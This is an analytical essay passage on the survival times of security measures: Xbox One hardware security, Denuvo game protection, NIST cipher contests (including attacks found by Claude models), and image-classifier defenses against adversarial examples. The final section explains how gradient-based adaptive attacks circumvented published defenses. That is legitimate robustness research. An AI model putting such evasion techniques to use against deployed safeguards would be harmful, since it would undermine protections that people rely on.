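Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) reported in March 2026 that security researcher Markus Gaasedelen had broken its security, 12 years and four months after its release. Gaasedelen attacked the code fixed in the console's chip. Every later check depends on that code, so the attack gave Gaasedelen control of everything that runs on top of it. Microsoft cannot repair the affected consoles because the code is part of the silicon.

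Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes this as the first compromise of the console at that level, and says hackers had eventually modified other consoles of the same era. The attack is physical and works only on early Xbox One hardware. It required custom equipment and a very large number of attempts, and the article describes repeating it as far beyond most development teams. Gaasedelen demonstrated a break on the first hardware version that ordinary owners can't yet repeat, and the later versions are censored cases.

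The Xbox One is the best evidence in this field that a manufacturer can protect a device for a decade even when attackers have it at home. Microsoft designed the chip, the console and the operating system together and could update the software over the network. Attackers may also have had less reason to break the console, because from 2016 Microsoft let owners switch an ordinary one into a developer mode and run their own programs.

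Adding the Xbox One's 148 months to the hackers' table would bias the average upward, because people discuss that console for how long it lasted. A fair extension of the table would need every console released since 2010, including the ones that were broken quickly and that nobody writes about any more.

### Denuvo before 2026

Each console provides only one survival time, while Denuvo provides one for every game that uses it. Denuvo is a protection for PC games that an Austrian company of the same name introduced in 2014. Publishers buy it to add to their own protection and make the game hard to alter. A customer's copy normally contacts Denuvo's servers when the game first starts, and again only if the computer changes substantially. For most of Denuvo's history, crackers, the people who remove copy protection from software, had to work on each game separately.

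The time it took to crack Denuvo rose and fell as the software changed. According to Techdirt's *Denuvo Strikes Back* (2017), the group CPY cracked *Mass Effect: Andromeda* ten days after its release. Other games from the same spring, such as *For Honor* and *Sniper Elite 4*, used a version of Denuvo introduced that February and were approaching two months without a crack. The publisher of *Mass Effect* then added the newer Denuvo in an update. Pirates could no longer keep up with the game's updates, but they could still play the older, cracked version.

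Later in 2017, the new version failed too. Schneier, in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, wrote that crackers were regularly defeating Denuvo within a day, and that they expected a fifth version soon. Protection on games released a few months apart that year could therefore last one day or two months, depending on which version of Denuvo the publisher had bought. Games that share a version are not independent tests of copy protection, because the skill needed to crack the first helps with the rest. A base rate should therefore count the handful of Denuvo versions rather than the individual games.

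### What a few weeks are worth

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, used the variation in cracking times to estimate what an early crack costs a publisher. He studied 86 games with Denuvo released on the online store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise online's *Games*.

Publishers rarely release sales figures, so Volckmann had to estimate them. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he used the number of new user reviews on Steam and, for single-player games only, combined it with the average number of people playing. These figures can show relative changes, such as sales falling by a fifth from one week to the next, but not how many copies the publisher sold.

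All games sell less as they get older, so a drop in sales after a crack doesn't by itself show that the crack caused it. Volckmann compared cracked games with similar ones that were still uncracked. In the fifth week after release, for example, one game might have been cracked for a month while another was still uncracked. The difference in their sales estimates the effect of the crack, provided that crackers don't systematically crack certain kinds of games first. If they cracked the most popular games soonest, the comparison would combine the effects of piracy and popularity.

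He found that price, user ratings, popularity, genre and gameplay did not predict how soon a game was cracked, TechSpot reports. Among games that interested crackers, the timing looked random. With only 86 games, he could have missed a modest relationship. The result is still surprising, since one would expect a famous game to attract more effort and be cracked sooner. Perhaps so few people could crack Denuvo that the date depended mostly on what they happened to be working on.

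After a crack appeared, a game earned about 19 per cent less in each week that followed. The total loss depended on when that started:

| Crack appears | Loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| In the first week | about 20% |
| After 6 weeks | about 5% |
| After 12 weeks | near zero |

These figures come from WN Hub's *Study* (2024) and are consistent with each other if sales are concentrated near release. If a crack takes a fifth of all later sales but only 5 per cent of the total, about three quarters of the revenue must have come in before it. By the twelfth week so little revenue remained that Volckmann saw hardly any reason to keep Denuvo, which many players dislike, and recommended that publishers remove it. Some large publishers do remove it after launch, though most wait about a year, according to KitGuru.

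A publisher can therefore benefit from a protection that it expects to fail. Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, presents it as protection for the weeks after launch, and a crack in the twentieth week does not contradict that claim. The claim held up reasonably well before 2023. According to KitGuru, games in Volckmann's study usually went uncracked for their first 12 weeks, so the median survival time was above 12 weeks. This delay is valuable because sales of a new game decline quickly. A similar delay would be less useful against misuse that remains equally harmful for years.

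### The class break of 2026

A forecast based on Volckmann's games would have greatly overestimated how long the protection on a game released in the spring of 2026 would last. In late 2025 the groups MKDev and DenuvOwO developed a bypass that left Denuvo in place and fed it false information. They no longer had to take apart each game's protection, which had been the slow part. TechSpot reports that *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert*, two of the largest releases of early 2026, were bypassed within hours.

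Older games were cracked at the same time. Crackers and their followers keep a public list of uncracked Denuvo games, and by late April 2026 the only single-player games left on it were for virtual-reality headsets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected*. Some of the games that had dropped off the list had been on sale for years. They had lasted that long because the old cracking method was slow, though their survival had looked like a sign of strength. All of them were then cracked within a few months, whatever their age. A survival curve that treats each game as a separate case can't predict this, and would have shown a low hazard for the old games right up to the class break.

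These were all breaks by the definition used here, because people could play the games without paying. But they were not complete cracks, since they didn't remove Denuvo. Users had to weaken the security of their own computers to run the bypass, particularly in its early versions, and some preferred to wait for a complete crack. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* points out that before the bypass, Denuvo had usually protected a game's sales in its first weeks.

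Irdeto announced that it was working on a countermeasure. One game from that spring, *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection*, took a few days to break instead of a few hours, apparently because its protection was somewhat harder to bypass. The publisher 2K Games and Denuvo reportedly added a compulsory online check every 14 days to several titles, including *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. The bypass can't fake the response from Denuvo's servers, so a pirate needs a full crack to get around the check. The check also locks paying customers out of the game when their connection or Denuvo's servers fail.

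This repair moves part of the defense out of the customer's reach. It works only because 2K Games can still update the software its customers run, and a pirate who already has an unlocked copy has no reason to install the update.

### How fast one cracker works

Full cracks of Denuvo games also became more frequent, and most of the attention went to an anonymous cracker called voices38. PlayGround.ru's *Статистика* puts voices38's "average cracking time" at nine to ten days, based on 33 games between 14 October 2025 and 4 August 2026. This average doesn't necessarily show how long Denuvo now protects a game.

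The figure of 8.9 days is the average gap between one crack and the next (294 days divided by 33 cracks). It measures how productive voices38 was and does not take into account when the games came out. For example, voices38 cracked *FIFA 20*, which was released in September 2019. If nobody else had cracked it first, it survived for at least six years, but it still adds only one to the count of cracks.

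The gaps between cracks also depend on when a cracker chooses to publish. Sobiraj (2026) reported in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich* that voices38 released five cracks at once in September 2026 after a pause of 21 days. This counts as one gap of 21 days and four of zero, but the zeros do not mean that four of the games lasted less than a day.

### The lawsuit

On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California. It accuses the cracker of bypassing its protection on 26 games, and asks for damages and an order barring voices38 from cracking any Denuvo game in future. Denuvo doesn't own the games, so it can't sue for copyright infringement and relies instead on the DMCA, the law that had kept Ferguson from publishing in 2001. Van der Sar believes this is the company's first case against a cracker in a US court (*Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38'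 for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). The list of games was already out of date when Denuvo filed it, because voices38 had released more cracks.

The suit's clearest effect has been on DenuvOwO, a group it did not name, which had bypassed more than 60 games and disbanded within two weeks of the suit. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that a member cited the legal risk. This could slow down new bypasses even if Denuvo itself does not improve, because when only a few people can break a defense, the hazard rate falls if one of them gives up.

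The rate of new Denuvo cracks may not fall for long. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, mentions a forum user's suspicion that every DenuvOwO release contains the source code of the bypass, which would make it fairly easy for others to continue the group's work. Another group, RUNE, had also learned to defeat Denuvo by then, even in games that add a second protection, VMProtect.

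Voices38 responded to the lawsuit on Reddit by saying that everything would continue as normal, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). In October the court allowed Denuvo to demand account details from Discord, Reddit and Valve, the company that runs Steam. Discord had almost nothing left on file, Reddit objected and handed over nothing, and Valve's records for seven accounts pointed to several different countries. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* reports that in November Denuvo told the court it still had no name or address and asked for another 90 days. Voices38 has so far continued to release cracks, including one for *Phantom Blade Zero* a few days before that report.

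## Ciphers and hash functions

Cipher designers have to state how much work it should take to break their cipher, which sellers of copy protection rarely do. A broken cipher is therefore easier to recognise and date than a cracked game or console.

### What a cipher claims

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects much of the world's internet traffic and stored data. In AES-128, its smallest version, the key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, and everything else about the cipher is public. An attacker can always try every key, but there are 2¹²⁸ of them, a number with 39 digits. The claim for AES-128 is that no attack takes appreciably less work than this. A published attack that takes much less work breaks the cipher, at least in theory.

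A hash function has no key. It turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and a digital signature on a document is computed from that fingerprint. If a forger can find a collision, meaning two documents with the same fingerprint, a signature on one will also be valid for the other. With a 128-bit fingerprint, trial and error should produce a collision after roughly 2⁶⁴ attempts, so a designer who chooses that length is claiming that nobody can find one with less work.

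Such claims can still be hard to check. Bernstein gives the example of Kyber, an encryption method that NIST later standardised. NIST required that an attack take at least 2¹⁴³ elementary operations, its estimate for an AES-128 key search. Kyber's designers estimated that breaking their smallest version would take between 2¹³⁵ and 2¹⁶⁵. Whether it meets the minimum also depends on how one accounts for the attacker's memory use. Most broken designs fall so far short of their target that these uncertainties don't matter, but a few come close to it.

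The claims cover only the mathematics. A programming mistake can expose messages encrypted with a sound cipher, but the counts below exclude such mistakes.

### Fifteen candidates for AES

In 1998 NIST published 15 candidates to replace its ageing standard cipher, DES. The entrants included teams from IBM and RSA Laboratories, who had good reason to look for flaws in their own designs before submitting them. Bernstein estimated that attackers publicly broke about five of the 15 within 12 months.

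NIST drew up the list before anyone knew which designs would fail, but it has only fifteen cases. Five were broken within a year, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 62 per cent for the true one-year break rate.

### The 69 submissions of 2017

A big enough quantum computer could break the methods that now let strangers agree on a key or sign documents online, so NIST asked for "post-quantum" replacements. On 21 December 2017 it posted 69 submissions from 260 people, a much larger group than the one two decades earlier. Cryptographers had attacked eight of them within ten days, 22 by the end of 2018 and 30 by the end of 2019, according to Bernstein and Lange in *Crypto horror stories*.

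Some of those attacks only showed that a design was weaker than its makers had said. Bernstein later applied a stricter rule, counting a submission as broken if published work showed that its smallest proposed version was easier to break than AES-128. He ignored later repairs and counted unclear cases as unbroken. By this rule, attackers broke 21 of the 69 submissions during the first round, which ended in January 2019, and 12 of the remaining 48 by 1 November 2023, for a total of 33, or 48 per cent of the 69.

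In 20 of these 33 breaks, the attack was either demonstrated or so fast that it would clearly work. One recovered a secret key in less than a minute, and another decrypted a message faster than its intended recipient could. For the other 13, cryptographers estimated on paper how many operations the attack would take, and the estimates range from 2³⁵ to 2¹²¹. None of the breaks used a quantum computer, although the contest sought designs that could resist one.

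The constant-hazard formula gives the yearly hazard for each period. The first round lasted about 1.1 years and left 48 of 69 designs unbroken, so the hazard was ln(69/48)/1.1, or 0.33 per year. The next period lasted 4.75 years and left 36 of those 48 unbroken, so the hazard was ln(48/36)/4.75, or 0.06 per year. The papers that Bernstein cites show that ten of the twelve later breaks had come by the end of 2020, so this second period can be divided further.

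| Period | Unbroken at start | Broken | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 to January 2019 | 69 | 21 | 0.33 |
| January 2019 to November 2023 | 48 | 12 | 0.06 |
| *January 2019 to December 2020* | 48 | 10 | 0.12 |
| *January 2021 to November 2023* | 38 | 2 | 0.02 |

The first-round figure is close to that for the AES candidates, about a third of which were broken in their first year. If the first-round hazard had continued, only about 10 of the 69 designs would have been unbroken by November 2023, instead of 36.

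A mixture of weak and strong designs would explain much of the fall, but cryptographers had also stopped studying many of the designs. In July 2020 NIST reduced the field to 15, and few people had a reason to attack the ones it dropped. The two designs broken after 2020, Rainbow and SIKE, were both among the 15. Two breaks among 15 designs in a little over three years is a hazard of roughly 0.04 per year, about twice the figure for all the survivors. The higher figure is the better one for forecasting the life of a cipher that people are still trying to break.

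Bernstein used his results to test the optimistic hypothesis that at least 90 per cent of submissions to a new contest would be secure. He tested the same hypothesis for the designs that survived the first round and for those that NIST selected, and it failed in all three cases. If each selected design had had only a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of seeing as many failures as there were would have been less than 1 in 4,000.

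### Why NIST's choices did worse

Twelve designs were broken later: 10 of the 28 previously unbroken designs that NIST kept (36 per cent) and 2 of the 20 that it passed over (10 per cent). This is embarrassing for NIST, which had called security the most important factor in its evaluation.

Bernstein calculates that someone choosing 28 designs at random would have had less than a 1% chance of doing as badly as NIST did. This probably overstates how unusual the result is. His figure is the chance that at least 10 of the 28 chosen designs fail and no more than 12 of all 48 do. If the 12 failures are taken as given, the chance that a random choice of 28 includes at least 10 of them is about 4%.

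Even the 4 per cent figure assumes that the breaks were independent, but the ten selected designs that were broken include four rank-based designs that fell together. Two more, LEDAkem and LEDApkc, were so similar that their designers merged them, and they fell to one attack. If each of these groups counts as a single design, NIST selected 24 designs and 6 of them failed. A random choice would do that badly about 19 per cent of the time. The two passed-over designs that fell were broken in the same paper, and counting them as one design too lowers the figure to 9 per cent. Either way, the evidence that NIST chose worse than chance is weak.

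Bernstein hypothesized that NIST preferred fast designs and that fast designs are weaker. This is still plausible but hard to test, because NIST described the features of the designs it selected without saying how much weight it gave each one.

His other explanation, that selected designs attract more attacks, applies mainly to designs with no close relative in the contest. Future attacks could still reverse the comparison. In Bernstein's example, if cryptographers broke six more of the passed-over designs and none of the selected ones, 18 of the 48 would have failed, or 37.5 per cent, and NIST's 36 per cent would be slightly better than average. The record of the passed-over designs is therefore a poor guide to how long ciphers last.

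### Forty new signature schemes

NIST held a further contest, for digital signatures only. Two of the signature methods it had already chosen rely on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, so it wanted alternatives in case someone found a flaw in that mathematics. Submissions closed on 1 June 2023, and NIST evaluated forty schemes in the first round, according to its page *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2022, since updated).

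| Date | Schemes remaining |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 40 |
| October 2024 | 14 |
| May 2026 | 9 |
| July 2026 | 8 |

NIST drops schemes that are slow, produce large signatures or duplicate a better one, as well as those that are broken, so this table is not a survival curve. Counting every departure as a break would give a hazard of about 0.5 per year, well above that of the 2017 submissions in their first year. In the status report on the second round, Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) attribute the choice of nine schemes to public feedback and internal reviews, which cover much more than attacks. Attackers did break several of the forty schemes within weeks of their publication. To get a rate comparable to the one for 2017, someone would have to apply Bernstein's rule to all forty, including the 31 that NIST eliminated.

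The last departure, HAWK's, was certainly due to a break. On 14 May 2026, NIST advanced HAWK and eight other schemes to a third round that it expected to last about two years (NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026)). On 28 July the AI company Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours. The attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest size, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the larger sizes are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to provide the strength its designers had claimed. Longer keys would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

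NIST has marked HAWK as withdrawn, which leaves eight candidates, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting. The withdrawal came about 17 hours after public disclosure, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, but Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June, so the 17 hours don't measure how long they needed to check it. HAWK survived about 38 months, from the June 2023 deadline to the public break.

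The nine finalists came from four mathematical families, according to *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026), and HAWK was the only one that used lattices. Of the remaining eight, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA are variants of a fourth candidate, UOV, so a single attack that works on all four could eliminate half of the eight.

### Lifetimes of well-known designs

The contests show how quickly new designs fail, but to see how long a cipher lasts once it is widely adopted, one has to look at individual cases. The intervals below run from publication to the first public break of each kind.

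| Design | Published | Break | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES, shortcut on paper | January 1977 | 1992 | about 15 years |
| DES, key found by search | January 1977 | June 1997 | 20 years 5 months |
| MD5 | April 1992 | August 2004 | 12 years 4 months |
| SHA-1, shortcut on paper | April 1995 | February 2005 | 9 years 10 months |
| SHA-1, actual collision | April 1995 | February 2017 | 21 years 10 months |
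| Rainbow | 2005 | February 2022 | about 17 years |
| SIKE (method behind it) | 2011 | July 2022 | about 11 years |
| AES | November 2001 | none | over 25 years |

DES had a key of only 56 bits. Before NIST's predecessor adopted it, critics objected that a rich attacker would eventually be able to try every key. In June 1997, volunteers pooling their computers found a key this way. A year later, a machine costing under $250,000 did it in 56 hours. Both searches succeeded because computers had become cheap enough to do this much work, and neither contradicted the claim that breaking DES takes about as much work as trying the keys.

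This kind of erosion is predictable. If the price of computing halves every two years, each additional bit of key length adds two years of protection. AES-128 keys are 72 bits longer than DES keys, so ordinary computers would threaten AES-128 in the 2140s as seriously as they threatened DES in 1998, 144 years earlier. A large quantum computer could make that date much earlier.

Nobody could have predicted when the hash function MD5 would fail. Its designer conjectured that finding a collision would take about 2⁶⁴ operations, but in 2004 Chinese researchers used a flaw in the design to produce collisions with far less work. Specialists had been warning about MD5 since the mid-1990s, yet many systems still relied on it years after the break. In 2012 investigators found that the spyware Flame had used an MD5 collision to pass as a genuine Microsoft product. The collision method was new to academic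 researchers, so a government may have known how to break MD5 before the public did.

A theoretical attack on SHA-1, MD5's successor, was published in 2005, twelve years before the first actual collision. Users who acted on the 2005 result had ample time to switch to another hash function. Open-weight AI developers can't count on such a delay, but cipher users often get one because cryptographers publish an attack as soon as it takes less computation than the design's claimed security level, even if nobody can run it yet.

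Rainbow and SIKE were broken without such notice. Rainbow, a signature scheme, was a finalist in NIST's contest when a researcher showed in February 2022 that an ordinary laptop could recover a key in 53 hours on average. SIKE, an encryption method, was broken that July, a few weeks after NIST had selected it for a fourth round. The attack took about ten minutes on a single processor core against a version meant to match AES-128, as Bernstein reports. A later improvement took 11 seconds against a larger version. Counting from NIST's posting of the submissions in December 2017, Rainbow lasted 50 months and SIKE 55 in the exact form that people would have used. Cryptographers had been able to look for the flaws since the underlying ideas were first published, which was three or four times as long for Rainbow and more than twice as long for SIKE.

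AES has lasted a long time, and few cryptographers consider it broken. A 2011 paper reduced the computation needed to find an AES-128 key by a factor of about four, which could count as a break under a strict definition, but a saving that small makes no difference to anyone's security. Cryptographers pay more attention to attacks on weakened versions. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers try to break versions with fewer. They first broke seven rounds in 2000. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had made the best attack of its kind on seven rounds between 200 and 800 times faster. This was a large improvement on a problem experts had worked on for decades, but the attack is still completely impractical and does not extend to eight rounds.

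A newly published cipher has about a one-in-three chance of being broken in its first year, so the lifetimes of these famous designs are a poor guide to how long a new one will last.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers by an internal version of Claude on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. One proves that a quantum computer could solve certain structured-lattice problems much faster than previously known as the problems get larger. Two NIST standards, ML-KEM (the standardised form of Kyber) and ML-DSA (for signatures), rely on structured lattices. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that results in the other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

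Anthropic had shared the work two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of cryptographers. The panel concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than older attacks do. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. The panel called the scale "galactic", a term for methods that outperform others only on problems far larger than anyone will ever face.

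This is not a break by the definition used here, because the designers claimed only that attacking the standards would take at least a certain amount of work, and the most efficient known attack takes as much work as before. The paper does weaken one reason for believing that claim by showing that the extra structure in these lattices can help an attacker. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether the improvements will make the actual standards easier to break. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, to use the highest security level they can support, and to combine methods based on different mathematics.

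Both standards descend from submissions that NIST posted in December 2017, so they are censored cases with almost nine years of survival. They are also used much more heavily than most of that group. About 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, now uses ML-KEM, according to Martin. The software typically combines it with an older method, so an attacker would have to defeat both.

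### A break without a date

On 2 December US agencies warned that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency called these "a significant threat", while three agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

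Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They also said that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the November lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

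Nobody outside can yet compute a survival time, because the algorithm hasn't been named and its release date is therefore unknown. There is also no break date. The weaknesses have been announced but not yet publicly demonstrated, so a strict table would still list the algorithm as unbroken. If the weaknesses are in the public-key methods that the new standards replace, the survival time will be long, because those methods date from the 1970s and 1980s. The cause of failure would then be a design flaw rather than cheaper computers.

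### Whether AI changes the hazard rate

HAWK is the only cipher or signature scheme in these groups with a dated break by AI, and this one break doesn't prove that the hazard has risen. Nine candidates entered the third round in mid-May 2026. At the old rate of 0.06 breaks per candidate per year, the chance of at least one break among them by early December would be about one in four, so an ordinary year of human cryptanalysis could also have produced one break.

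The effort involved is stronger evidence. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review. The person who supervised the model was not a specialist in lattice cryptography, and Anthropic estimates that the work cost roughly $100,000. At that price, someone could analyze all forty of the 2023 schemes in the same way for $4 million. Public cryptography has always been limited by the time of a few hundred experts, who must leave most designs barely examined. If AI removes that limit, the calendar hazard should rise most for the neglected designs, such as the 20 that NIST passed over in 2019 and the many minor ciphers inside commercial products.

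The evidence on old and heavily studied ciphers is mixed. Anthropic also tried its model on LEA, a cipher for small devices, and on Serpent, the runner-up to AES. The model found practical attacks on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds and 6 of Serpent's 32, and made small gains against several other designs, but it broke none of the full ciphers. The December announcement, however, concerns cryptography that protects the internet today, and suggests that at least some long-surviving designs were weaker than their records implied.

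The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that AI became good at breaking ciphers at about the best possible time, because the world is still choosing replacements for the old public-key methods. Unless AI defeats all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on, the surviving designs will deserve more confidence than before. On this view, the hazard will rise sharply for a few years while AI finds the weak designs, then fall below its old level.

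That forecast depends on AI's ability levelling off. If models keep improving, a design's resistance to the models of 2026, or to 25 years of human attack in the case of AES, does not show that it can resist later models. According to Anthropic, language models went in a single year from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. If attackers keep improving at that speed, the hazard could keep rising even for designs that have not changed.

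The time it takes to check new attacks may delay their entry into the public record. An attack that recovers a real key is easy to confirm because anyone can run it, as Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). A modest speedup to an impractical attack takes much longer to confirm. Computer-checked proofs help, but an expert still has to check that the computer proved the right statement. Claude took about a week to find the faster attack on seven-round AES, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct.

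A proper estimate of the new hazard would also need data on failed attacks. Companies announce the designs that their models break but rarely list those that held, so the published cases don't show what fraction of the attacked designs were broken. CIRG has asked AI laboratories to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. With those figures, cryptographers could for the first time measure a cipher's survival in hours of attack as well as in years.

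## Defenses against adversarial examples

The designer of a defended image classifier usually claims that it will still label a given percentage of pictures correctly, say 80 per cent, after an attacker has altered each one within a stated limit. Anyone who has the program can test this by altering a thousand pictures within the limit and counting the correct labels. It is therefore as easy to tell that such a defense has been broken as it is for a cipher, and breaking the defense usually takes far less work.

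### How a small change alters the answer

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each possible label. Many researchers test defenses on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 color photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three color values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. An ordinary network labels about 95 per cent of the photographs correctly.

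If x is the original picture, y its correct label and f the classifier, an adversarial example is a picture x + δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y. In the usual test, the attacker may raise or lower each brightness value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. On a scale from 0 to 1, this limits each entry of δ to ±8/255, or about ±0.031.

The changes work because there are so many of them. Suppose that moving one number by 8 in the right direction lowers the network's score for "truck" by 0.002. If the effects add up, moving all 3,072 numbers lowers the score by about 6, which could easily put "airplane" ahead. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Attackers find the right direction for each number by calculating the gradient, which measures how the network's output responds to a slight change in each input. Real networks are more complicated,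 but many behave roughly this way when the changes are so small.

An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate the gradient exactly. The defenses from 2018 and 2020 in the table below were all claimed to withstand such an attacker. Someone who downloads an open-weight language model has the same knowledge and can change the weights as well as the input.

### Dates of release and break

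The intervals below start when a defense first appeared in public, which is often months before a conference publishes it.

| Defense | First public | Re-examined | Interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | November 2015 | July 2016 | 8 months | Broken |
| Ten detection methods, from seven papers | August 2016 to April 2017 | May 2017 | 1 to 9 months | All evaded |
| Seven defenses at ICLR 2018 | October 2017 | February 2018 | 3 months | Six broken fully, one partly |
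| Adversarial training | June 2017 | February 2018 | 8 months | Claim held |
| Cascade adversarial training | August 2017 | February 2018 | 6 months | Claim held |
| Thirteen conference defenses | 2018 and 2019 | February 2020 | a few months to about two years | All broken |

The median interval for the seven detection papers is three months. Seven defenses accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, also survived for about three months. The conference had posted them online for public comment by late October, and attacks on them appeared within days of the acceptance announcement at the end of January.

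### Tests with the wrong attacks

Most of these designers had tested their defenses, sometimes at length, but against attacks that nobody had designed for them.

Defensive distillation was the first prominent defense. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a second network on the probabilities a first network had assigned, instead of on plain labels. They hoped this would make the second network less sensitive to small changes in its input, and they reported that the success rate of attacks on one network fell from 95 per cent to under 0.5 per cent.

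Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made a distilled network give the wrong label they had chosen for 96.4 per cent of pictures of handwritten digits by changing about one pixel in twenty. The same attack, which they had tuned for the distilled network, succeeded on only 86 per cent of pictures against an undefended one. Distillation had made one method of finding adversarial examples fail, but it had not removed the examples.

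In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that their defense also withstood a second existing attack. Even if correct, this result did not show that the defense would withstand an attacker who had studied distillation. In August, Carlini and Wagner (2016) raised the attack success rate to 100 per cent in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. By May 2017, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original defense and proposed a repaired version.

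Meanwhile, other researchers tried to detect and reject altered pictures instead of labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten such methods. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five methods gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple sets of pictures.

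One of the ten detectors flagged 98.5 per cent of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner took the detector into account, they succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10 per cent larger than those needed on an unprotected network. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that an attacker who adapted to a combination of detectors could defeat it with small alterations, and that the combination was not significantly harder to defeat than its individual parts.

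ICLR 2018 accepted nine defenses whose designers claimed, without offering a proof, that they could withstand a fully informed attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined all nine in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. These defenses added randomness or awkward calculations that made the gradient useless, so standard attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. One defense, for example, randomly resized each picture before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and his colleagues found a practical way to account for the randomness and reduced the accuracy to zero.

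Designers partly learned from these failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reported that existing attacks had broken many defenses without any modification. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported that by 2020 nearly all new defenses were tested against an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defense, compared with a third in 2018 and close to zero in 2017.

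Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they studied, using only well-known techniques. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that worked on an earlier defense without considering how to change it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues shared the results with the designers before publishing. Twelve of the thirteen teams accepted that the attack worked, and the other did not reply.

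Better testing had therefore not yet helped defenses survive longer. Schneier's Law predicts this, since a designer who thought of the right attack would probably have changed the design. A designer also has to rule out every attack within the limit, while an attacker needs only one that works, so the failures don't show that the designers were careless.

### Adversarial training

Two of the nine ICLR defenses kept their claims, and both were forms of adversarial training. The better-known version comes from Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, who posted it in June 2017. During training, the computer attacks each picture with the network as it currently stands, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered picture correctly, and repeats this for the whole of training. In symbols, the computer looks for weights θ that minimise the average over all pictures of

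max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), taken over every δ within the limit,

where L measures how wrong the answer is. The computer can't find the true maximum, so it uses the worst alteration that a strong attack can find.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that the network's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 47 per cent when each number in a picture could be changed by up to 8. This did not contradict anything Mądry and colleagues had claimed. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which lowered the accuracy to about 44 per cent. They tested more than 50 models with it and found most of them less robust than their designers had reported.

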